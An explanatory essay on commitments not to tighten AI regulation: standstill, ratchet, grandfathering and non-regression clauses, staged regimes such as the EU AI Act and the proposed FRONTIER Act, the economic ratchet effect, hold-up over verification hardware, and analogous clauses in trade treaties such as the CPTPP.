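# Promises not to tighten AI rules: ratchet clauses and grandfathering in staged AI governance

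## What a promise not to tighten AI rules says

A promise not to tighten a rule is a commitment, usually by a government or the parties to a treaty, that later versions of the rule will be no stricter than an agreed earlier version. The common forms are standstill clauses, ratchet clauses and grandfathering, all much older than AI. They matter for AI because most AI rules arrive as staged regimes, in which duties, inspections or penalties begin at different dates and the later stages are partly undecided at the start. A company that accepts the early stages does not know what the later ones will require, so it has a reason to ask for a limit.

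Suppose a government asks the few companies that train the largest AI models to let outside inspectors work in their offices, read internal test results and publish reports on the risks they find. The companies agree on one condition, that no later rule may require more of them than the inspectors do now.

The bargain is invented, but roughly similar inspectors exist. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic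 cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

Under those terms, "what the inspectors do now" in the companies' condition could mean six people, the present list of open and closed files, or the general task of judging risk. If an inspector later concludes that she cannot judge a new model without seeing its architecture, a rule that let her see it would break a promise about access but keep a promise about the task, because she would still be doing the same job. A person familiar with the evaluators' negotiations told Reuters, in the report that NDTV carried, that disputes arise because information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks.

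### Standstill, ratchet, grandfathering and non-regression

Trade lawyers have the most settled vocabulary for such promises. A standstill clause is a promise that a rule will not become stricter than it was on a fixed date. A ratchet clause also bars a party that has loosened a listed rule from returning to the stricter version. A European Commission paper, *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016), explains the difference with an example about foreign ownership. A country commits in a treaty to let foreigners own 30% of a domestic company, and later decides by itself to allow 40%. Under a standstill clause it can return to 30% at any time, but no lower, while under a ratchet clause it must keep allowing 40% for investors from its treaty partner.

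The same logic works for any rule that could be scored for strictness. Suppose a rule stands at 10 when the government makes its promise. The government later loosens it to 6, regrets this, and wants to tighten it to 8. A standstill at 10 allows the change, since 8 is still below the level on the fixed date. A ratchet forbids it, because loosening the rule to 6 also lowered the ceiling to 6.

Grandfathering instead exempts what already exists on a cut-off date from a new rule, either for a time or for good. If the rule is at 6 on that date, the government may later raise it to 8, but only newcomers have to meet the 8. Companies, models or factories that already existed stay at 6 for as long as the exemption lasts.

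A non-regression clause is the opposite promise, made to the people the rule protects, that their protection will not fall below its present level. Some treaties have a stronger version, the progression clause, which requires each new commitment to go further than the last. With a non-regression clause at 10, the government could not have gone down to 6.

| Promise | From 10 down to 6 | Then from 6 up to 8 | Then up to 12 |
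|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill at 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratchet | Yes, but for good | No | No |
| Grandfathering, cut-off date while the rule is at 6 | Yes | For newcomers only | For newcomers only |
| Non-regression at 10 | No | Does not arise | Yes, directly from 10 |

The effect of a standstill depends on when the government signs it. If the companies had obtained theirs while the rule was at 6, it would have forbidden 8, just as the ratchet does. So a company that expects rules to tighten wants the date fixed early, and one that expects a temporary loosening would prefer to wait until the loosening happens.

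The word "ratchet" is also confusing, because people outside trade law often use it for rules that can only get tighter. Here it has its trade-law meaning of rules that can only get looser. A ratchet discourages experiments, because a government that would otherwise try 6 for two years may stay at 10 if it knows that it can never go back.

### Four ways for a rule to become stricter

A rule can become stricter by covering more parties, imposing heavier duties, requiring more intrusive checks, or raising penalties. These can change separately and in opposite directions, and real rules don't come with a score that combines them.

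The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the United States Congress, shows all four in the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It proposes federal oversight of the most advanced models and is not law.

Coverage depends first on a training compute threshold, here 10^26 calculations used to train a model, and then on the developer's finances. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so without a new act of Congress coverage could only shrink. This is slightly odd, since the same provision tells the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let a developer do more with fewer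 calculations and so seem to be a reason to lower the compute threshold.

A law can instead require a regulator to keep its rules up to date, even if that means tightening them. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for each developer's safety plan, review them at least once a year and update them as needed, with no limit on how much an update could add.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The organization would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Its licence application would have to explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in how developers build models, and it would lose the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. The text, by contrast, caps the penalty for a breach at $1 million per violation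 per day, and only Congress could raise that cap.

A developer learns very little from a promise that "the rules will not get stricter" under such a law, because the promise may cover only some of the rules. A promise about the thresholds would still allow the duties to be tightened in the annual update, and a promise about the duties would still let inspectors ask for new kinds of evidence. The trade clauses have the same limit. *Services and investment in EU trade deals* points out that, with or without a standstill or a ratchet, governments may still introduce rules that treat domestic and foreign firms alike, such as capital requirements for banks. A foreign-owned bank can therefore face much heavier regulation even if the government fully keeps to a standstill on ownership.

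For inspections, the most important distinction is between an obligation, which is what a party must do or allow, and a method, which is how the inspector checks it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026, sets an obligation but almost no method. Each company commits itself to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets up a common auditor nor specifies a single way of testing; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards. Adding a promise of "no new obligations" to this text would leave nearly everything about the audits open, while a promise of "no new methods" would freeze methods that do not yet exist.

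It matters which part a promise freezes because enforcement strength is the joint effect of coverage, the chance that someone detects a breach, and the penalty that follows. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum, the largest possible fine for a single violation that lasts 100 days is $100 million. If the chance of detection is one in two, the developer faces an expected fine of at most $50 million. If that chance drops to one in ten because the inspectors' methods no longer suit the models, the expected fine falls to at most $10 million, even though the penalty and the duty haven't changed. For a developer below the thresholds, the expected fine is zero at any rate of detection. This calculation is crude, because a court order or a ruined reputation can hurt a developer more than a fine, and detection rates for AI rules are unknown. Since the three parts multiply, a government that has frozen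 one can sometimes make up the loss by strengthening another, unless it has promised not to tighten that one too.

### Which AI regimes are staged at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the largest. It began to apply in February 2025 and should take full effect in August 2028, with some exemptions for systems already on the market, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. In 2026 the EU's lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for the technical standards that companies could use to show that high-risk systems comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies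 had published one of these standards, and the European Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Much of the method for showing compliance with obligations set out in 2024 is therefore still missing.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have acted before Congress, each writing a law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and audits under the Illinois law begin in 2028. Congress has spent much of 2026 debating whether to stop the states through pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own, often stricter, rules.

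The federal proposal has taken three forms in six months, each containing a different promise. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development in exchange for federal audits of the largest developers. Both the freeze and the audits would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act of July dropped the time limit. Under its section 9, states could no longer place "new substantive obligations" on companies that develop AI in three areas: disclosing risks, submitting to outside audits and reporting incidents.

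That wording's resemblance to a standstill is partly misleading. A standstill would leave existing state laws in force and stop only later additions. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, and the bill never defines "new". A great deal of money would depend on whether an audit duty that Illinois has already enacted, but that starts in 2028, counts as new.

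On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would replace the July text's ceiling on what states may demand of developers with a floor, which is much closer to non-regression. Under the outline's "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which makes the floor version more likely than it looked in the summer, though an outline is a weak basis for a forecast.

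Voluntary arrangements are also staged, but more loosely. The White House accord has no legal force, but it allows for its measures to enter laws or regulations later, as Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies have therefore signed a first stage that a stricter one could follow. Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, and METR is in the highest tier. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and calls them a first phase.

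International agreements on AI are still drafts and proposals. They would almost have to be staged, because some of the inspection equipment does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would need special-purpose hardware inside the data centres, and another data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential computations. States that signed such a treaty now would accept an obligation years before anyone could show them how it would be verified.

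### A promise that someone can check

The phrase "no stricter rules" is too vague to test against any of these regimes. A testable version must state who promises what, to whom, for how long, and what happens if they break the promise.

A promise not to tighten AI rules may bind one level of government but not another. Under the July bill, Congress would have bound states such as California and New York for the benefit of developers, but the federal Under Secretary could still have added duties every year. Whether Congress could also bind itself is a separate legal question.

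People who agree on most other things disagree about how long such a promise should last. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, objected to even a three-year bar on state laws. Keith (2026) quotes him in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, asked for one consistent national standard across all 50 states, which a standard that lapses after three years would only partly give companies.

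The consequences of a breach are the part that promises most often leave out. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the November agreements and accepts that they plausibly satisfy the White House accord, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. If he is right, the only consequence so far has been criticism. A pre-emption clause is stronger because a court can refuse to enforce a state law that violates it.

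The bargain with the inspectors makes clear that the government promises and the companies benefit, but little else. "More than the inspectors do now" could refer to duties or to methods, and the condition has neither an end date nor a remedy. A version that a court could apply might read: until the end of 2031, the government will not require any company that trained a model above 10^26 operations before 1 January 2027 to open categories of information beyond those in an attached list; if it does, the company may refuse the extra access without penalty. This is a standstill on one part of the method, limited by grandfathering to companies that qualified before the cut-off date. The government could still send more inspectors, cover smaller developers, add reporting duties or double the fines, but it could not require these companies to reveal a model's architecture before 2032, even if models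 had changed greatly by then.

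## Why regulated parties want the promise

Companies want a promise of no stricter rules most obviously because stricter rules cost money, but that alone gives a government no reason to grant it. The more serious argument is that without the promise, regulated parties hide their capabilities, delay investments or stay out of an agreement altogether. If so, a regulator may end up with weaker enforcement by keeping every option open.

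### Hiding a cheap audit

Suppose an AI developer has written software that cuts an audit from two months to two days, and nobody outside the company knows about it. If the developer shows the software to the regulator this year, it gains, say, $2 million from quicker audits. But the regulator then knows how little an audit costs the company, and next year she asks for four audits instead of one, along with much more detailed records, which costs the developer $3 million.

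Whether the developer shows the software depends on how much it values next year's money. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one dollar next year. The developer shows the software only if this year's gain of 2 is at least as large as next year's discounted loss of 3d, which requires d to be at most two thirds. That corresponds to an interest rate of at least 50% a year, which would be normal only for a company desperate for cash. At a more ordinary d of 0.9, next year's loss is worth 2.7 today, so the developer doesn't show the software, and the regulator gets neither the higher standard nor the cheap audit.

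If the regulator credibly promises not to raise the standard, the developer avoids the loss and gains 2 by being open. A limited or less credible promise can also be enough. With d at 0.9, the developer would still be open if the regulator kept next year's extra cost below about 2.2, or if the developer saw slightly more than a one-in-four chance that she would keep a full promise. So a government that wants openness can often get it with much less than a freeze.

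Economists call this the ratchet effect, which shares only its name with the ratchet clauses of trade law. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. In his model, an enterprise knows the rule that updates its target over many periods, and it weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that follow.

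Suppose a firm earns $1 for each unit it produces above its target, and each year the target moves halfway towards the previous year's output. One extra unit this year earns $1, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. Without discounting, the later losses add up to $1 and cancel the gain. With a yearly discount factor d of 0.9, the firm keeps about 18 cents. In general, it keeps (1 − d)/(1 − d + dk) of each dollar, where k is the share of the gap that the target closes each year. A patient firm therefore has less reason to perform well than an impatient one.

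### What the first period reveals

The loss of 3 in the audit example was an assumption. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (working paper 1983, journal version 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole derive such a loss from what the regulator does not know. They also drop Weitzman's assumption that the planner commits to an updating rule in advance, because they think real planners rarely do.

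In their model, a planner buys output from a firm that is either efficient or inefficient. The firm knows which it is, but the planner knows only the odds. She pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit. Because public money is costly to raise, she wants to pay no more than the firm's costs. But she must pay enough to keep an inefficient firm in business, and an efficient firm makes a profit on those terms. The more likely she thinks the firm is to be inefficient, the higher the bonus she sets and the larger the efficient firm's profit. An efficient firm therefore gains by looking inefficient.

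In each of two periods, the planner sets her terms and the firm produces. Before setting the second period's terms, she updates her beliefs about the firm from its first-period output. If an efficient firm produces the amount that suits it best, it reveals that it is efficient, and in the second period she pays it just enough to cover its costs. It can instead copy an inefficient firm's output, which sacrifices some profit in the first period but means it can keep its profit in the second.

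An efficient firm weighs that sacrifice against the discounted later profit. When the sacrifice is comparatively small, efficient firms always hide their efficiency and the planner learns nothing (economists call this pooling). When it is large, they reveal their efficiency. In between, an efficient firm hides with some probability, so low output makes the planner more confident that the firm is inefficient, but not certain.

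The planner can get an efficient firm to reveal itself by raising the first bonus, since hiding then costs the firm more. In the paper's worked example, costs rise with the square of output. If an efficient firm is twice as productive as an inefficient one and d is 0.9, she must set the first bonus about 34% above the level she would choose if she already knew the firm's type to be sure that the efficient firm reveals itself. Alternatively, she can set terms so harsh that an inefficient firm stops producing, which makes an efficient one easier to identify. Freixas and colleagues prove that this is sometimes her best choice even when she would otherwise want both kinds of firm to operate. The equivalent for AI would be an opening standard that drives out weaker developers in order to learn about the stronger ones, which seems a wasteful way to collect information.

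The planner does worse when nobody can observe the agent's effort and the agent is free to quit after the first period. Tirole and Laffont (1988) find that in this setting, without commitment, no first-period scheme gets agents of every ability to reveal how able they are.

A planner who can commit never does worse than one who can't, because she could always commit to the plan she would have followed anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest that planners still don't commit because a successor may not feel bound, writing a plan for every contingency takes a lot of work, and planners pick up new information from other sources along the way.

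The underlying problem is time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best before the other side acts is no longer best afterwards. The regulator gains by promising not to use what she learns from a developer's software, but once the developer has shown it to her, she gains by using what she has learned. Even a conscientious regulator has good reason to order stricter audits if she discovers that a company could bear them at little cost. Companies know this, so they ask for a clause rather than rely on friendly assurances.

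### Evidence from laboratories and Japanese televisions

The ratchet effect is hard to measure because a firm that hides its ability well leaves no trace. Cardella and Depew (2016) note in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* that anecdotes of deliberately restricted output in workplaces are plentiful, but the behavior is hard to identify. Much of the direct evidence therefore comes from experiments.

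Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had students and managers in China play a game between firms and planners. The managers had field experience of such dealings. The experimenters varied the stakes and whether the instructions mentioned planners and managers or used neutral terms. Play moved towards pooling, in which more productive firms pass as less productive ones, but only gradually and never completely. A fivefold increase in the stakes produced much more strategic play at the start. Realistic wording made the managers more strategic but hardly changed the students' behaviour. People therefore seem to learn to hide their productivity, and to learn faster when the stakes are high and the setting is familiar. Large AI developers have both high stakes and a familiar setting, so I would guess that they would learn faster than the participants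 did.

Competition also affects whether people hold back. In an experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), participants earned a piece rate and could expect lower rewards later if they produced a lot. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) reports that participants systematically held back when they faced no competition.

Gallier and Sturm's own experiment tested the opposite promise. In each period, members of a group divided money between a private account and a common fund that benefited everyone. In one version they could give whatever they liked. In another, nobody could give less than in the previous period, and in a third everybody had to give strictly more, roughly as the Paris Agreement on climate change requires of each country's successive pledges. Standard theory predicted the same total in all three, but both restrictions made people start substantially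 lower, and the later increases didn't make up for it, so the total fell. The players' main fear seems to have been free-riders rather than a regulator, so this effect is related to the ratchet effect but not the same. Still, it suggests that a progression clause can lead parties to open with very small commitments. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, a ban on lowering pledges raised contributions when players could watch each other and revise their pledges in real time.

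The best real-world example is Japan's programme for energy-efficient appliances. Since 1999, officials have based each standard on the most efficient product on the market, and every manufacturer must then meet it on a weighted average of its sales, as *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* describes. A company that launches an unusually efficient television therefore raises its own future standard. Good performance can also bring the next standard forward. Japan's Energy Efficiency Standards Subcommittee reported that 98.2% of television models on sale in December 2008 met that year's standard, and that the review began earlier than planned because nearly all products exceeded the targets.

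Amano and Ohashi (2018) studied television makers in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*. According to Gallier and Sturm's summary, firms held back on efficiency so that they could keep selling less efficient sets. But Amano and Ohashi also note that a firm may want a tighter standard if it would hurt its rivals more. Amano (2015) finds that firms are more likely to hold quality down when the market is concentrated or when their cost structures are similar. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, so on concentration alone we should expect some holding back. It is much harder to tell from outside how similar their audit costs are.

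The Japanese programme suggests that a regularly revised standard can do better than one that rarely changes, even when companies game it. Officials seldom revised the earlier standards and set them mostly by negotiation with industry; according to the *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*, they failed to bring enough improvement. The subcommittee called the later gains in televisions remarkable, though it had a part in the policy it was judging. Anyone who uses the ratchet effect to argue for a freeze therefore has to show that gaming does more harm than leaving the standard unchanged.

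### Equipment that a later rule could make worthless

A company with nothing to hide may also want the promise. Economists call it hold-up when one side spends money on something useful only in its dealings with the other, and the other side then changes the terms. An investor that expects this doesn't invest.

Verification hardware in data centres fits this description closely. The scheme that Harack and colleagues describe relies on narrow-purpose devices, and a device that only proves compliance with one set of rules has little resale value if the next set requires a different device.

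Suppose the hardware for a large data centre costs its owner $100 million and saves $30 million a year on human inspections for five years. Ignoring interest, the owner gains $50 million. If the regulator stops accepting the hardware after two years, the owner has saved only $60 million and loses $40 million. An owner who thinks the chance of that is above about 56% won't install the hardware, and a cautious owner will refuse at a lower probability.

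A promise to accept the device as proof for five years would solve this. It would cover only the method of proof, whereas the promise in the audit example had to limit how demanding the standard itself could become. The regulator could still add obligations, as long as the old device still counted as proof of the old ones. A company that cites its hardware costs to ask for a freeze on all obligations is therefore asking for more than the hold-up argument supports. The government could also pay for the hardware, and the owner would then have no investment to lose and no need for a promise.

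However, the two problems can arise in the same device. Once hardware can report how many chips are running, making it also report what they are running may take fairly little extra work. An owner that proves in the first stage that detailed reporting works has weakened its best argument against more of it in the second.

### Joining before the later stages are known

The participation argument applies even before anyone has revealed a secret or bought a device. A state will join a treaty only if it expects the benefits to exceed the burden, and in a staged regime much of that burden is still undecided when states sign.

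A hypothetical state values an AI treaty at 10. The first stage costs it 4, and the second will cost either 2 or 12, with equal odds, depending on what the parties decide later. The expected total is 11, so the state stays out. If the treaty caps the cost of the second stage at 6, the expected total falls to 8 and the state joins. The cap matters only if the parties later want the expensive version. Even then, the state is bound by the first stage and by half of the second, whereas without the cap it would not have joined at all. The promise therefore trades some later strictness for wider coverage.

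For AI, part of the burden is the risk of exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to prove compliance also seems to make it less secure. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that future treaties may have to cover some of that work. A government could accept a device that counts computations in commercial data centres but still refuse to sign because it fears that the second stage will reach its intelligence services. Such a government would probably care more about a limit on where inspectors may go than a limit on cost.

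This argument applies only where a party can refuse. States can decline treaties and companies can decline voluntary accords like the one signed at the White House, but a developer cannot decline a domestic statute, although it can lobby against the bill or threaten to move abroad. Legislators should therefore give the argument less weight than diplomats do. A right to withdraw could also reassure a nervous state without limiting the later stages, but the state would be most likely to leave when those stages became demanding.

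### When the promise costs more than it brings

The models above deal with a firm that is more capable than it looks. The same clause also protects a developer whose systems turn out to be far more dangerous than anyone thought when the government gave its promise. Such a developer benefits most from the promise, and the public loses most. Developers may also know more about their own risks than the regulator does. One that privately expects trouble will value a freeze more than one that doesn't, so eagerness for the promise is weak evidence that a developer expects trouble.

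The promise also rewards companies that bargain early. They negotiate when the regulator knows least, and they gain again if she tightens the rules only for later entrants. AI developers would then share the television makers' interest in raising their rivals' costs, and a company that already had a promise could support strict rules for everyone else.

Whether the promise is worth giving depends mostly on how much the regulator will learn later and how fast the risk changes. Suppose openness now is worth 10 to the public, and there is some chance that the standard will prove too low. If it does, being unable to raise it causes harm of 5 in the first year. The table shows the longest promise, in whole years, for which the expected harm does not exceed the benefit.

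| Chance that the standard proves too low | Harm stays at 5 a year | Harm doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 10 years | 3 years |
| One in two | 4 years | 2 years |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. When the risk grows fast, the promise has to be so short that doubts about the other inputs matter less. For planning purposes, Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres. If either assumption is roughly right, a long promise about thresholds or about which data centres count would be unwise, even before counting any loss of detection as inspection methods age. A two-year promise to accept a particular device would be much easier to defend.

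The regulator also gains less from a promise if outside evaluators are good enough to learn the same things without the company's goodwill. Evaluators with employee-level access, like those now working at Anthropic, may notice a cheap way to run an audit even if the company doesn't volunteer it.

Freixas and colleagues note that Bengt Holmström, an economist who studied planners who can make binding commitments, found that a revision procedure announced in advance is better than a fixed scheme, despite the ratchet effect. For AI audits, a regulator could publish a maximum yearly increase in requirements. She could also promise never to tighten a company's standard because of what that company volunteered, while staying free to act on accidents, outside research or evidence from other developers. That promise would address the concern of the developer with the two-day audit without protecting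 a developer whose models proved dangerous. But the regulator cannot unlearn what she has seen, and a court would find it difficult to tell whether she tightened a standard for a permitted reason. The maximum increase is cruder, but anyone can check whether she has kept to it.

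## Standstill and ratchet clauses in treaties

Trade negotiators have been writing promises not to tighten rules into treaties for decades, and arbitrators have to apply those promises to actual laws. Most of these clauses are in chapters on services and foreign investment. They exist because almost every country has some laws that would breach the treaty on the day it takes effect, such as limits on foreign ownership of airlines. Negotiators rarely get rid of all of these laws, so they list many of them as exceptions and must then settle what a country may later do with a listed law.

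### How a treaty lists its exceptions

The CPTPP, a trade agreement between countries around the Pacific, contains both a standstill and a ratchet. The United States abandoned an earlier version in January 2017, and the remaining eleven countries signed the present one in March 2018. According to *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*, it took effect for the first six countries on 30 December 2018 and for Viet Nam on 14 January 2019.

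The services chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, lets countries list exceptions to four duties. A country must treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own (national treatment) and no worse than those of any other country (most-favoured-nation treatment). It may not impose certain limits on the market, such as a quota on the number of suppliers, or make foreign suppliers open a local office before they can sell from abroad. The investment chapter adds duties towards companies that set up in the country, including not requiring them to buy local goods.

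Each country lists in Annex I its existing laws that breach these duties. Each entry names the sector, the law, the level of government and the duties it breaches. The country may keep a listed law, renew it promptly when it expires, and amend it on one condition. A national law left off the list has no such protection.

The CPTPP covers every service that its members have not excluded, so its duties apply automatically to new industries. Countries that joined before they had any AI policy therefore made promises about AI services.

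### The comparison point

A party may amend a listed law only if the change does not make the law less compatible with the treaty than it was "immediately before the amendment". This wording creates the ratchet because the comparison is always with the latest version of the law. CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada, has the same wording in its investment article, as reproduced on Lewik's page *Article 8.15 Reservations and exceptions CETA*.

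Viet Nam negotiated a standstill instead of the ordinary ratchet for its first three years. Until January 2022, an amendment to one of its listed laws only had to be no less compatible with the agreement's obligations than the law had been when the agreement took effect for Viet Nam. Viet Nam could therefore loosen a law in 2019 and restore the original version in 2021. The ordinary ratchet applied from 2022, which gave Viet Nam a reason to reverse any loosening it regretted before that deadline arrived.

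The three years came with two conditions. Viet Nam had to give the other countries at least 90 days' notice before tightening a law again. It also could not withdraw a benefit from a foreign supplier that had already taken "concrete action" in reliance on it. The second condition amounts to grandfathering inside a standstill, since the restored rule would apply only to suppliers that had not yet acted on the looser one.

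The annex on express delivery contains a much softer standstill. The countries confirm their "desire" to keep the market at least as open as it was on the date of signature, and a country that thinks another has failed to do so may ask for consultations. One chapter therefore uses three comparison points: the date of signature, the date of entry into force, and the moment before each amendment.

### A local auditor for foreign AI

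Suppose a CPTPP country requires foreign AI providers to hire a local auditor, while domestic providers need no audit. This breaches national treatment, so the country lists the law in Annex I when it joins. Two years later it amends the law to let foreign providers hire a qualified auditor from any country. Then a foreign model causes a serious incident, the provider's overseas auditor refuses to hand over its working papers, and the government wants to restore the local-auditor requirement.

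Under the ratchet, Annex I no longer protects the requirement. The law immediately before the amendment accepted any auditor, and the amendment would make the law less compatible with the treaty. The ratchet applies even though the requirement was lawful when the country joined and the incident showed why it was useful.

Under Viet Nam's temporary wording, the government could restore the old law in full, but it would have to give 90 days' notice, which is a long wait after an incident. A provider that had already signed a contract with an overseas auditor might also be able to keep using that auditor, and the provider whose model caused the incident would probably have such a contract.

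The government would be worse off if it had repealed the whole law instead of amending it. Both wordings protect amendments to an existing law, and a law that parliament passes again years later is arguably neither an amendment nor a prompt renewal. A government that wants to experiment should therefore suspend a listed requirement and include its return date in the suspension. It could then argue that the return was part of the original amendment, although the text doesn't settle this.

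The government could also apply the same audit rule to everyone. But requiring auditors to have a local office could still breach the treaty's duties towards foreign audit firms, which are also service suppliers. The safest version would require every provider, domestic or foreign, to hire an accredited auditor, based in any country, that agrees in advance to hand over its papers. This would address what went wrong in the incident. Domestic providers would also have to pay for audits, and that cost may be why the original law exempted them.

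The CPTPP has general exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, and a broader exception for measures that a country considers necessary for its essential security. A government could rely on these after a serious enough incident, but under the health exception it would have to explain why it needed a local auditor when a duty to share documents might be enough.

### Reserving room for later rules

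Annex II would have avoided the problem. It lists whole sectors or activities in which a country may "adopt new or more restrictive" measures, according to the explanatory notes published by Global Affairs Canada. If a country had reserved the auditing of AI systems there against the relevant treaty obligations, it could drop the local requirement and bring it back as often as it liked.

However, a country has to make the reservation before the treaty is concluded. Under the investment chapter, as Global Affairs Canada publishes it, changes to either annex must follow the treaty's amendment procedure, so the other countries would have to agree. Few negotiators in the 2010s would have thought to make a reservation for AI audits. Negotiators today can foresee the need for one, although their partners may ask for something in return for a wide reservation.

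Listing a law in Annex I is also risky if its details will be set later. According to Global Affairs Canada's notes on the annex, an entry covers the listed law and "any subordinate measure" that a government adopts under that law and that is "consistent with" it. NAFTA, the older agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, had the same wording, and a dispute over it cost Canada more than C$17 million.

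Canada had listed a law from the 1980s that makes offshore oil companies spend money on research and training in Newfoundland. In 2004 new guidelines set a target for the research spending, and two investors, Mobil and Murphy, took Canada to arbitration. Sands's *Partial Dissenting Opinion* explains that the three arbitrators agreed that the guidelines fell under NAFTA's rules on performance requirements. They disagreed about whether the guidelines were "consistent with" the listed law and so shared its protection.

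The majority decided in 2012 that they did not. Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page lists damages of C$13.893 million for Mobil and C$3.401 million for Murphy, plus interest, awarded in 2015 for the years 2004 to 2012. An Ontario court refused Canada's request to set the award aside.

ABlawg (2013), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, criticised the decision for creating a "one-way ratchet" for guidelines and regulations. On this reading, a government that at first uses only part of the freedom in its reservation may be unable to use the rest later. The arbitrators split, and later tribunals don't have to follow the decision. But the risk is serious for staged AI laws, which often begin with a general duty and leave a regulator to set the numbers. A country that wants to list such a law should write the heaviest burden it might impose into the law, or use Annex II.

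### What the clauses leave alone

Rules that treat everyone alike, such as bank capital requirements, normally fall outside the ratchet. A country that orders every large AI developer to report incidents within 24 hours can usually shorten the deadline to two hours without breaching any of the listed duties. The CPTPP's article on domestic regulation recognises the right to introduce new regulations, and under it countries need only "endeavour" to base licensing and technical standards on objective and transparent criteria. The services chapter excludes government procurement, so it does not limit how strict a government can be about the AI services it buys.

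The market-access duty forbids some limits even when they apply to everyone equally. For example, a law that licensed only three companies to offer frontier models would be a quota on suppliers, whatever their nationality. A cap on the computation used in a training run is probably allowed, because a footnote to the market-access article exempts limits on the inputs to a service from the ban on output quotas.

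A rule can also set the same terms for every company but affect almost only foreign ones. If Canada or Japan copied the $5 billion revenue threshold from the American FRONTIER Act, the duties would fall mostly on American companies. The United States is outside the CPTPP, but Canada has made it similar promises in other agreements. National treatment applies only between companies "in like circumstances", and under the CPTPP governments can cite legitimate public welfare objectives to argue that two companies are not alike. A threshold based on risk should therefore be easier to defend than one based on revenue.

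### Bans on demanding source code

Digital-trade chapters can restrict AI inspections even when the inspections apply equally to every company. Many of these chapters prohibit governments from demanding source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. This limits how governments can inspect AI systems, but they remain free to add safety obligations.

The trade agreement that Britain and India signed in 2025 is a recent example. Article 12.15, in the UK Government's *Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, bars either country from requiring access to source code that belongs to a person of the other. "Source code" covers an algorithm embedded in the code but not the same algorithm written out in prose, so a regulator can still demand a written explanation of how a system works.

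The exceptions are fairly wide. A company can be required to preserve its code and make it available by a regulator, a court or a "designated conformity assessment body" (an organisation that a government appoints to check products against its rules). The request must relate to an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. Under a footnote, this includes requirements that promote "algorithmic accountability". Whoever receives the code must guard it against disclosure and show it only to people essential to the task.

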